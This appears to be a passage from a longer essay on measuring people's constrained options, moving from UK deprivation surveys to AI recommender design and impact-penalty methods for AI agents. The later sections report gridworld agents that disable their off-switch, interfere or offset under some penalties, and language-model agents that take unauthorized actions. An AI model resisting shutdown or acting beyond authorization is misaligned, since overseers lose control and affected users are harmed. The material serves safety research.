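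Suppose three people have no internet at home. The first can't afford it, the second has an illness that makes screens unbearable, and the third says he has no use for it. Simple absence counts all three, the wider definition counts the first two, and the financial definition counts only the first.

The choice of definition changes the official figures noticeably:

| Group | Financial lack, usual threshold | Wider lack, same threshold | Wider lack, threshold one item higher |
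|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 28% | 31% | 24% |
| Working-age adults | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Pensioners | 11% | 15% | 10% |

It also changes who is in the group. The first and last columns give almost the same total for pensioners, but only 72% of the pensioners counted under at least one of those two measures were counted under both.

DWP chose the financial definition for most items. For eight that hardly anyone would choose to go without, such as a warm home, it counts anyone who lacks the item, whatever the reason. It argued that the financial definition fits a measure of poverty and makes little difference to the kinds of people counted. It also wanted to drop the answer "another reason", which had become the most common one during the pandemic but explained nothing.

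That is a sensible choice for a poverty statistic but a poor one for an option record. A woman who can't attend an evening course because of a disability lacks the option as much as a woman who can't pay. A builder should use the wider definition and replace "another reason" with the obstacles that matter locally, such as childcare or the last bus. The builder should also store every reason a person gives. If she says that a course is too expensive and that she doesn't want it, DWP's ranking keeps only the expense, and a recommender that did the same would keep offering her cheaper courses she doesn't want.

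### The income-gradient test

Both definitions of "constrained" rely on people's own answers about what they don't want. They can therefore miss people with adaptive preferences, who want less because they believe less is within reach. Someone who has never been able to afford a holiday may stop thinking of holidays as something she wants. She will then answer "do not want", and she won't count as constrained under either definition.

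DWP had commissioned the London School of Economics to review its measures. In *Review of the UK Material Deprivation Measures*, McKnight, Bucelli and colleagues (2024) concluded that people underreport what they can't afford for this reason. They recommended checking whether "do not want" answers vary with income, a pattern known as an income gradient. If people at every income were equally free to choose and had similar tastes, about the same share of each income group would go without an item by choice. If that share falls as income rises, it suggests that some poorer people's answers reflect what they can afford.

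DWP ran this test on its data for the year ending March 2024. The table below shows the percentage of pensioners who lacked an item and said they did not want or need it, or that it was not relevant to them. The columns divide the whole population, not just pensioners, into fifths by income after housing costs.

| Item | Poorest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
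| Computer or tablet | 23% | 20% | 13% | 8% | 3% |
| Home internet | 17% | 15% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| Home contents insurance | 11% | 7% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Going out socially each month | 13% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Three meals a day | 11% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 9% |

Because of the ranking, these figures leave out anyone who also mentioned money, health or another reason. So nearly one in four pensioners in the poorest fifth had no computer and named no obstacle to having one. In the last row, poorer pensioners were hardly more likely than richer ones to say they didn't want three meals a day, so they were not just giving that answer to everything.

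If 3% of pensioners would freely choose to go without a computer at any income, the other 20 percentage points in the poorest fifth represent about 360,000 people. But that assumption may well be wrong, because poorer and richer pensioners differ in more than income.

One difference is age. According to Berthoud, Blekesaune and Hancock, in *Ageing, income and living standards*, older pensioners in Britain are more likely to be poor than younger ones, and they are also more likely to have retired before computers were common at work. Habit may matter too, since a retired office worker will probably be more comfortable with a computer than a retired cleaner. Among working-age adults, the figures for computers were only 4% in the poorest fifth and 0% in the richest, as one would expect if much of the pensioners' gap came from age and habit. Some of the gap may also reflect reasonable choices,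 since a person with few possessions has less reason to insure them.

The data also have weaknesses. One person answers the household questions for everyone at the address, so when a pensioner is recorded as not interested in the internet, that may be her son's opinion. About a quarter of the pensioners come from households that were asked an older set of questions. DWP filled in their answers to the new questions, partly by copying answers from similar households.

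The gradient is therefore good evidence that "do not want" doesn't mean the same thing at every income, but it can't show how many people have adapted. Habit and adaptation can also overlap as explanations. If a woman never learned to use a computer because she could never afford one, her lack of interest is a habit caused by a lack of money.

In response, DWP began counting three more items as lacking whenever people don't have them, whatever the reason: clothes that children feel comfortable wearing, enough bedrooms for older children, and heating, electrics and plumbing that work. It kept asking why people don't have computers and the internet, because some people do choose to go without them. The 23% of poorer pensioners therefore count as not lacking a computer. DWP also considered whether the wider definition would catch more pensioners with adaptive preferences and found that it might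 add little. This is unsurprising, because both the wider and financial definitions exclude people who say "do not want".

A builder can easily run the same test. If people who live further from a bus route answer "not interested" more often, the system should treat that answer as weaker evidence of what they want when it comes from those who live furthest away.

### The dispute over "cannot afford it"

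Peter Townsend's 1979 study of British poverty, which founded this field, counted people as lacking an item if they did not have it, whatever the reason. Anyone who rarely had a cooked breakfast, for example, counted as lacking one. David Piachaud objected in 1981 that people may choose to go without such things, and asking people for their reasons became standard practice. In *Poor Britain*, Mack and Lansley asked whether it is right to leave out people who say they do not want an item.

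McKay (2004), in *Poverty or preference*, made the opposite criticism of the new practice. Using two British surveys from 1999, he found that people disagreed widely about which items families should be able to afford, and that some social groups were more likely than others to say they lacked an item by choice. He also questioned whether people who said they could not afford an item really could not. Of the people who said they could not afford two or more necessities, 99.8% had at least one item that the public did not consider necessary. McKay concluded that these families went without necessities because they preferred to buy other things, not because they were poor.

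The 99.8% figure is less damaging than it looks because, as McKnight and colleagues point out, the "unnecessary" items were hardly luxuries. They included cars, which lacked majority support as a necessity but are essential to someone who lives in the countryside or needs one for work. A family that buys a car to get to work and then can't afford a holiday hasn't shown a preference for luxury.

Still, McKay's argument exposes an ambiguity. Suppose a woman has £100 left at the end of the month, and a course and her heating bill each cost £100. When she says she can't afford the course, she means that she would have to go cold to take it. Her menu contained two options, the course with a cold home and a warm home without the course. It would be wrong to record either that she declined the course or that she could not have had it. The survey's second reason, "not a priority on my current income",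 fits her case best, and a builder should store it separately from "no money".

McKay also objected that the test makes people classify themselves. In *Poverty, preference or pensioners?*, Hick (2013) summarizes this as a requirement that people feel poor to count as poor. He also notes McKay's finding that older people were more likely to say they didn't want what they lacked, despite their lower incomes. In response, Hick used data from the British Household Panel Survey to build deprivation indices with and without the "cannot afford" test, then compared how consistent each index was and how well it matched other signs of hardship.

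The index with the test was more reliable overall. It also agreed better with people's own sense of deprivation and with most of the more objective measures. It did worse on ill health and, by one of Hick's two methods, on income. Hick says this is at least partly because people in poor health and on low incomes tend to be older. He concludes that the test helps to separate poverty from preference on the whole, but that concerns about older people are legitimate.

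This is a good answer to the claim that the test adds nothing. The agreement with people's sense of deprivation is weaker evidence, though, because adaptation could affect both measures. A person who has stopped wanting a holiday may also have stopped feeling deprived.

Crettaz and Suter (2013), in *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, looked for that effect using the Swiss Household Panel. They counted how many years from 2006 to 2010 each of about 1,300 people had spent below the poverty line, set at 60% of median income. They then analysed the same people's answers in 2010, holding constant current income, education, age, employment and household size.

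| Outcome in 2010 | Change for each extra year in poverty |
|---|---|
| Odds of being unable to afford three or more items, among people lacking the same number of items | −12.8% |
| Odds of lacking more items, for any reason | −0.6% |
| Income people said they needed to make ends meet | −5.4% |

The first row shows that after five years in poverty, the odds that people blamed a lack on money fell by half. Someone who would otherwise have had a 75% chance of saying "I cannot afford it" had a 60% chance. But the second row shows that long poverty made almost no difference to how many items people lacked, once their current circumstances were taken into account.

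These results fit adaptation well, but the study compares people who had been poor for different lengths of time and doesn't follow individuals as they change their minds. The groups may differ in ways the data don't cover. The five-year figure also depends heavily on the model, because only 1.8% of the sample, or about two dozen people, were poor in all five years.

Some of the answers people give do not adapt to poverty. Crettaz and Suter found that the number of years people had spent in poverty had no effect on their satisfaction with life in general. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2014) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012 and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and stayed low while they remained poor. The two studies suggest that poor people may stop naming what they lack without feeling any better about their lives. A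 system that stopped offering things because a person had stopped asking for them could therefore make a serious mistake.

Crettaz and Suter's Swiss index no longer fell with years in poverty when they weighted each item by the share of the population who considered it necessary. They suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that nearly everyone else regards as essential. Builders may therefore get more dependable answers by asking about widely valued options than about unusual ones.

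### Asking what people are able to do

Deprivation surveys start with what people have and work back to what prevented them from having more. Researchers can also ask about capability directly. Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, adapted the ICECAP-A questionnaire, which covers five areas of life: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. For each area, people rated on a four-point scale both what they were able to do and what they actually did.

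The 943 respondents gave 4,637 pairs of answers. The two answers matched in 86% of pairs. In 12%, people said they could do more than they did, and in 2% they said they did more than they could, which is impossible if they understood the questions. Of the 895 people who answered everything, 34% said they could do more than they did in at least one area. These gaps were most common for achievement (17%) and least common for attachment (8%), which covers love, friendship and support.

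The results don't support recording every gap between the two answers as an option the person had but didn't take. People in poor health were more likely to report gaps than people in full health (21% against 12% for achievement), and so were people caring for a relative. If illness and caring limit what people can do, they should lower both answers, which would look like a missing option instead of a gap. Al-Janabi suggests that these people may have been thinking of what they could do in other circumstances, such as before they fell ill. Their gap would then represent an obstacle rather than a free choice.

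People with degrees also reported more gaps. They may have had more options to turn down, or they may have been better at telling the two questions apart. The survey included no question about why people's answers differed, so it can't show whether either explanation is correct.

Al-Janabi also used a convenience sample, adding the questions to a survey of people whose relatives had had meningitis. Three quarters of the respondents were women and 45% had degrees, so the 34% figure shouldn't be applied to the general population. Printing the two questions side by side may have prompted people to look for a difference.

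A more serious problem is that people may not know their own capabilities. A person can say what she does from memory, but to say what she could do, she has to imagine trying and predict what would stop her. The Seattle families who expected landlords to turn them down would probably have said that they couldn't move to a better area, but many of them could with a navigator's help.

Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, asked 34 people to think aloud as they completed ICECAP-A. Of 170 answers, only 6 contained an error and another 10 involved a visible struggle. The total was similar for a standard health questionnaire (15 of 204), so capability questions are not unusually hard to answer. But people understood them differently. One man took "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" to be about whether he was worthy of them. Some people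 answered for the present and others for their future potential. Only some treated family commitments as a limit on their independence.

The researchers recommend telling people which period and which constraints to consider, and they expect concrete questions to be easier to answer. "Are you able to study?" specifies neither a period nor any constraints. A course app could instead ask, "With your current money and commitments, could you get to a class in town at seven next Tuesday, and home afterwards?"

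### "None of these" and "both are bad"

These studies questioned households and patients' relatives, not users of AI systems, so the case for applying their methods to AI rests more on reasoning than on evidence. Software has an advantage over an interviewer because it can present the question at the moment of choice.

The simplest question is a button marked "none of these". In the standard choice model, the button is one more option on the menu. If leaving without a choice has a value of zero, the probability of pressing it is:

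P(none | θ, C) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β r(c))), where the sum runs over every option c in C

Suppose the app shows a woman bookkeeping and Spanish, and β is 1. Under one hypothesis, bookkeeping is worth 2 to her and Spanish 0. Under the other, both are worth −2, so she would rather leave. She would press the button with probability 0.107 under the first hypothesis and 0.787 under the second. If the system starts with even odds, her press raises the probability of the second hypothesis, that she wants neither course, from 0.5 to 0.881.

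Closing the app is much weaker evidence, because people also close apps when the phone rings. If half of all visits end for unrelated reasons, closing the app raises the same probability only to 0.618.

"Both are bad" votes solve a related problem. To train a chatbot, developers often show people two answers and ask which is better. In the standard model, the result depends only on the difference in value between the two answers, so adding the same amount to both values doesn't change it. A system trained on such votes can learn which answer people prefer, but not whether either was any use. Adding a third button for "both are bad" provides that information. In the table below, β is again 1 and an answer that is just acceptable has a value of zero.

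| Value of the two answers | Share choosing the first, if they must pick one | Share voting "both are bad", if they can |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 50% | 2% |
| −1 and −1 | 50% | 58% |

Developers can easily lose this information. If they count "both are bad" as a tie, the system learns that the two answers were equally good, and the two rows look the same again. If they delete those votes, they lose the cases where people had no acceptable option. The vote belongs in the training data as a choice of neither answer, with both answers stored as the menu.

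However, neither button shows what the person wanted instead, or whether she wanted an option on the screen but couldn't use it. If the woman above couldn't afford bookkeeping, her real choice was between Spanish and leaving, and her pressing the button should raise the probability that she wants neither course to only 0.638. The app can find out which case applies only if she explains in her own words or answers a further question.

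### Failed searches

When people search, they say what they want in their own words. A woman who types "welding evenings" and finds nothing has named something she lacks, without anyone having to prompt her or list it first. An assistant gets the same kind of evidence when it has to tell a user that it can't do what they asked.

To use this evidence, a builder has to record why the search failed. The catalogue may contain no welding course, or it may have one listed under "metalwork". The search may have found a course that was full, too expensive or forty kilometres away. The first case calls for a new course, but the second needs only a better search engine. The log should keep the query, the number of results, any rewording the person tried, and whether they left without opening anything. Leaving without opening anything is ambiguous, because a person who only wanted a phone number may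 have found it on the results page.

Failed searches also undercount wants. People search for what they know by name and think the service might have. Someone who has looked for affordable courses ten times without success will probably stop looking, and the log will then show fewer failures even though she still has no course. This parallels Crettaz and Suter's result, and it means that a fall in failed searches does not prove the catalogue has improved.

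### Asking why after a refusal

The UK survey's second step adapts well to software. When a person dismisses an option, the app can ask why and use the answer to correct the menu it stored.

| Her reason for not taking the course | What the app does with the stored menu |
|---|---|
| I couldn't pay for it | Removes the course and records cost as the obstacle |
| Other things come first with the money I have | Keeps the course, together with its price |
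| My health or a disability prevents it | Removes the course and records the obstacle |
| I couldn't get there, or had someone to look after | Removes the course and records the obstacle |
| I hadn't noticed it | Removes the course and marks it as unseen |
| I don't want it | Keeps the course as a probable refusal |
| It isn't relevant to me | Keeps the course but marks her response as uncertain |

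The word "probable" matters because people may stop wanting what they can't afford, or be embarrassed to say they can't afford it. Suppose 100 people dismiss a course, 60 because they don't want it and 40 because they can't afford it. If three quarters of the second group admit this and the other 10 say they don't want it, the app receives 70 "don't want it" answers, of which 14% are wrong. Now suppose that long poverty halves the odds of naming money, as in the Swiss data. Only 60% of the second group then admit it, and 16 of the 76 "don't want it" answers are wrong, or 21%. A learner should use error rates like these to weight the answers. Researchers can estimate the rates by offering the course free to randomly chosen people and counting how many of those who said they didn't want it enrol.

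Assistants can ask for reasons in conversation, and some, like the one in *RealWorldShop*, already keep track of them. A builder should store the person's own words as well as the assistant's summary, because "it's a bit much for me" could refer to the price, the difficulty or the time, and the assistant will pick one of these when it summarizes.

### Leading questions and fatigue

The wording of a question can lead people to a particular answer. Asked "Was this too expensive?", someone who had no interest in the course may say yes because blaming the price is more polite. Almost anyone would probably say yes to "Would you like free childcare?", since they give up nothing by agreeing. An assistant has the same problem when it guesses a user's reason and asks them to confirm it, and its guess is based on the same estimate of the user that the question was supposed to test.

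A safer approach is to ask about a particular past occasion and let the person choose from a list of reasons in random order. She should also have room to answer in her own words, and the app should let her decline, since reasons such as debt or illness are sensitive. The record should include the question's exact wording, because a later change in the answers may only reflect a change in the question.

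Fatigue is a bigger problem for an app than for a yearly survey. Interviewers can hide the follow-up questions until the end of the list, but a person who uses an app every day soon learns that "not interested" opens a form. She may then stop pressing it, or tick the first reason she sees. Two precautions should help:

- **Ask rarely and at random.** If the app asks about one refusal in fifty, someone who dismisses ten courses a week will get a question about once every five weeks. The app has to log that probability so that it can weight the answers correctly.
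- **Make "yes" and "no" equally costly.** If accepting a course sometimes leads to a short question too, people have less reason to avoid refusing.

Some people don't answer even short questions, and they are often the ones with the fewest options. Al-Janabi and colleagues sent out 600 invitations and got 51 replies, a disproportionate number of them from better-off areas. To make up for this, they chose a varied group to interview. A builder can use information the app already has to see which groups rarely reply, then ask more people in those groups.

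Answers can be misleading when one person answers for another. McKnight and colleagues suspect that parents are more likely than children to say that a child doesn't want something the family can't afford, and they recommend studying whether surveys could ask children aged 11 and over directly. The same problem arises when a family shares an app account, or when a system asks a person's AI agent why she declined an offer.

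### Wants that nobody can name

People can't report that they lack something they have never heard of, however the question is worded. A list of options helps only if it includes the relevant ones. McKnight and colleagues recount that in Mack and Lansley's study, the public chose the necessities from a list of 35 items that the researchers had drawn up. The sociologist Björn Halleröd objected that the public had no say in what was on the list.

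The London researchers dealt with this partly by talking to focus groups from across the UK about 103 candidate items from earlier studies. They then tested a shortlist of 35 in the national survey. Focus groups can suggest items that experts have missed, especially if they include people who have been poor. For a course app, that would mean writing the list of obstacles only after talking to people who work nights or live far from a bus route.

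Asking about aims can also help, because people often know what they want to achieve but not which options would help them do it. A woman who has never heard of bookkeeping courses may still say she would like to do the accounts for her sister's shop. The app can match that aim to a course, describe the course in a sentence and ask whether she would have considered it. The possible answers should include "I didn't know this existed". Otherwise she will probably choose "not relevant to me", and the system will wrongly record that she wasn't interested.

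Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with, because the person sincerely believes her answer. In the Swiss data, the number of items people lacked barely changed with years in poverty, but the reasons they gave changed a great deal. A builder should therefore store what someone goes without separately from the reasons she gives. If she says she has no use for a course, the app can stop suggesting it for a while, but it should ask again when the fee falls or a night bus starts running.

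## Penalizing actions that shrink future options

Menu logs, lotteries and surveys provide evidence about options people already had or lacked. An AI system can also take options away through its own actions. A designer can discourage this by reducing the system's reward according to the options each action removes. This requires a model that predicts what will still be possible after each action, but no record of past menus.

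Researchers developed the main versions of these penalties between 2018 and 2020 for simulated agents on small grids. They wanted a robot to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase, even though no designer can list everything a robot mustn't break. The experiments are dated, but some designs for language-model agents reuse the formulas, and others run into the same difficulties.

### Relative reachability

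Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total reward at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, a is the agent's action, and s is the state, a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. The baseline state s′ is what the designer compares s with, such as how things would have been if the agent had done nothing. The penalty d measures the loss of options, and β sets its weight. (This β has nothing to do with the rationality parameter in the standard choice model.)

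Calculating d takes two steps. The first is to find the reachability of each state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N], where the maximum runs over every way the agent could behave

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor of at most one. If γ is 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state five steps away has 0.59, and a state the agent can never reach has zero. If γ is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y.

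The second step is to average the losses over all states:

d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0), where the sum runs over every state y

|S| is the number of states. Taking the larger of the difference and zero gives a "truncated difference", which counts losses and ignores gains.

Suppose an AI agent manages the rooms of an adult-education centre. The agent's model contains four possible future states, one for each course the centre could run next spring, and γ is 1. The agent can save money by giving up the lease on a workshop.

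| Future state | Reachability if the agent does nothing | Reachability if it gives up the workshop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping runs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spanish runs | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Welding runs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pottery runs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The action makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. If the landlord will remove the kiln next week whatever the agent does, pottery has a reachability of zero in both columns, and the penalty falls to 0.25.

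If the saving is worth 0.3 in task reward, the agent will keep the workshop only if β is above 0.6 in the first case and above 1.2 in the second. Discounting also penalizes delay. With γ at 0.9, an action that moved welding from one step away to three would incur a penalty of (0.9 − 0.729) / 4, or 0.043.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Its weakness is that people also change the world. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a hungry person at a conveyor-belt restaurant will eat a dish of sushi when it reaches the end of the belt. Eating the sushi rules out every future state that contains it, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which the researchers call "interference".

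Interference would be especially perverse in a system meant to serve freedom, because people often close off options when they use their freedom. A woman who spends her savings on a bookkeeping course can no longer spend them on Spanish lessons. An agent penalized for any loss of options relative to the starting state would have a reason to stop her from enrolling.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the baseline, the vase breaks. Once the agent has saved it, the states in which it is broken are a few steps further away than in the baseline, and with discounting this counts as a loss. The agent can avoid the loss by putting the vase back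 on the belt after collecting its reward, which is called "offsetting". At the education centre, an agent rewarded for getting someone to enrol might arrange her lift home and cancel it once she had signed up.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent has nothing to offset by putting it back.

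This baseline can miss delayed damage. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The usual fix is an "inaction rollout", in which the designer simulates doing nothing from both states for some time and compares the two futures.

Rollouts don't fully solve the problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not it closes the door afterwards, and once the door is open the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper therefore recommends measuring inaction from the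 beginning.

That recommendation brings back the baseline that had caused offsetting. When the agent closes the door or puts the vase back on the belt, it undoes an effect of its own earlier action, so a baseline that gives it a reason to do one may also give it a reason to do the other. A builder has to judge which is more likely in their system.

"Doing nothing" can also be hard to define. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. If the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

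The other bad incentive, indifference to further damage, comes from the way d measures loss. An older measure, unreachability, is 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Without discounting, it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

### The gridworld results

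The 2018 experiments tested these combinations on three small grids, with 10,000 practice runs for each agent and 20 repetitions. Two grids followed the sushi and vase examples above. In the third, a box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Agents scored 1 for the behaviour the researchers wanted and 0 for the behaviour they feared.

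| Penalty and baseline | Left the sushi alone | Kept the rescued vase safe | Kept the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | yes | yes | no |
| Unreachability, inaction | yes | only without discounting | no |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | yes | only without discounting | yes |
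| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi grid, 0.98 on the vase grid and 0 on the box grid. The first two grids therefore show mainly whether a penalty creates new problems, and only the box grid shows whether it prevents harm. Unreachability failed on the box grid because even the better route moved the box irreversibly, so both routes received the maximum penalty. With a starting-state baseline, the same measure passed the sushi test only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was again at its maximum whatever the agent did.

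The researchers also had two advantages that a builder would lack. They had a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and for each penalty on each grid, they tried eight values of β and kept the one that scored best on their own hidden measure of good behaviour. The experiments are good evidence about which bad incentives each design creates, but they don't show how well anyone could set the penalty without already knowing the right behaviour.

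Relative reachability also requires calculating the distance between every pair of states. A world with a thousand states has about a million pairs, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact calculation isn't practical beyond gridworlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals beside its main task and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue them:

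penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), where scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, R is the reward for the main task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The auxiliary goals don't have to be meaningful. The experiments used 30 random ones, and as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box grid. This works because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one often ruins others.

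The vertical bars make this a penalty on absolute change, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. An action that raises an auxiliary value from 0.2 to 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.6, as does one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. A truncated difference would give a penalty of zero for the increase and 0.6 for the decrease.

Dividing by the scale can make the problem worse. With one auxiliary goal, the penalty is 0.6 / 0.2, or 3, for the rise and 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75, for the fall. The penalty for opening options where there were few is then four times the penalty for closing them where there were many. With dozens of goals, the scale barely depends on any one of them, and the two penalties are nearly equal. In both cases, the penalty discourages a system from widening anyone's choice.

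Turner and colleagues penalized gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not deter an agent from disabling its off-switch. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing means it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises every auxiliary value by comparison. The full method passed all five of their gridworld tests, while a version that penalized only decreases disabled the switch. Relative reachability also disabled it, and failed the test for offsetting. But Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used absolute differences and the stepwise baseline, so the results support those two choices more than they support measuring goals rather than states.

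The 2018 study found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. The agent disabled its off-switch under truncated penalties but not under absolute ones. Krakovna and colleagues warned that absolute penalties can also hinder desirable change, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to give people more options.

The weight λ also has an upper limit of 1 in these experiments, above which the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue anything and every auxiliary value drops to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, which makes the reward for finishing 1 − λ. That reward is 0.33 when λ is 0.67 and negative when λ is above 1.

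### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The 2020 paper starts from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. It gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks:

bonus(s) = β · D · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. In the paper, each future task is to reach one particular state, and all future tasks are equally likely.

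On its own, this bonus leads the agent to interfere. Any future task that involves the sushi becomes impossible once somebody has eaten it, so the agent protects the sushi. Under Krakovna and colleagues' formal definition, the agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the reward for the main task is set to zero, any behaviour earns more bonus than following the baseline.

They remove the incentive by imagining a second agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents then pursue the same goal, and the bonus depends on the slower one. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the idle agent would need two steps. If the real agent has made the goal harder and now needs four, its value for that task is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, instead of 0.9², or 0.81. If instead the real agent needs two steps and the idle one needs four, the value is again 0.66, the same as if the real agent had not made the goal easier. If the idle agent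 could never reach the goal, the task adds nothing to the bonus.

In worlds without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and the paper proves that it never rewards interference there. But the filter removes the tasks that were out of reach to begin with. If nobody can get to the evening class because no bus runs, an agent gains nothing by making the journey possible.

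The table below shows the average number of unwanted effects per run. In this vase grid, the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. The last two columns come from puzzles with two or three boxes that the agent can push into irreversible positions.

| Extra reward | Interference with sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
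| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The neural network made the hardest puzzle feasible but still left about a third of the side effects. The weights in this study are more realistic than those of 2018, because the researchers used the largest β that still let the agent do its task. But they didn't include the vase on the belt, so the results don't show whether their recommended baseline leads to offsetting.

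### Adapting the penalty to language-model agents

A language-model agent that sends email and edits files sees only part of the world it acts on, and nobody can list all of that world's possible states. For this reason, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that the existing measures apply only to fairly simple settings such as gridworlds.

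Some such measure is clearly needed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something nobody had authorized, such as changing the wrong entry or contacting the wrong person. The rate differed by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed tasks about equally often, so training an agent only to finish its task doesn't reliably prevent unauthorized actions.

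Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends attainable utility preservation to agents that can't see everything. It replaces the value of each auxiliary goal with the agent's estimate of it:

penalty = (1 / k) Σ | E[uᵢ] before the action − E[uᵢ] after it |

Each of the k auxiliary measures is between 0 and 1. If the agent thinks an action would lower the chance that a user can recover a file from 90% to 40%, that measure adds 0.5 to the sum. The penalty ranks fourth among five objectives, after deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch and telling the truth, and before the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a higher objective.

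If the off-switch has its own objective, there is less reason to penalize gains elsewhere. A designer could try keeping Nayebi's separate term for the switch and counting only losses in the general penalty, so that the agent could widen people's options without being penalized. Nayebi uses absolute differences in both terms, so the proofs don't cover that change.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the requirement to calculate future values at all. Several smaller language models score each action the main agent is considering, and the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

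U(s, a) − λ Σ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

U is the main agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step, the weight changes according to what happened:

new λ = λ + η (loss − α)

α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight moves. With α and η both at 0.1, one violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady at one violation in ten steps. This solves a real problem with the older methods, which gave designers no principled way to choose the weight.

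They tested the method on text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. In one game, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the average reward was 55.5. An agent that always took the cautious default had no violations and earned 35.0.

The formula now measures how differently the overseers score two actions, rather than measuring options. If the overseer responsible for autonomy, one of five in the game, gave an action 9 out of 10 and the default 3, the difference would add 6 to the penalty, just as it would if the scores were reversed. The method also needs somebody to observe each harm after it occurs, and Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to rare catastrophes. A target rate makes sense for harms that people can repair, but is a poor guide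 when one mistake permanently removes an option.

### Training against destructive actions

An easier approach is to penalize specific actions that a program can recognize. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to do tasks by typing commands on a real computer system, and subtracted a fixed amount from its reward whenever a command was destructive, such as deleting a whole directory. The trained model averaged 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for a model rewarded only for success.

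It took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not achieve this by doing less. But both models succeeded on only about one task in ten, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance. When Li and Shi used a penalty with no reward for success, the agents stopped acting and completed no tasks. Attainable utility preservation with λ above 1 fails in much the same way.

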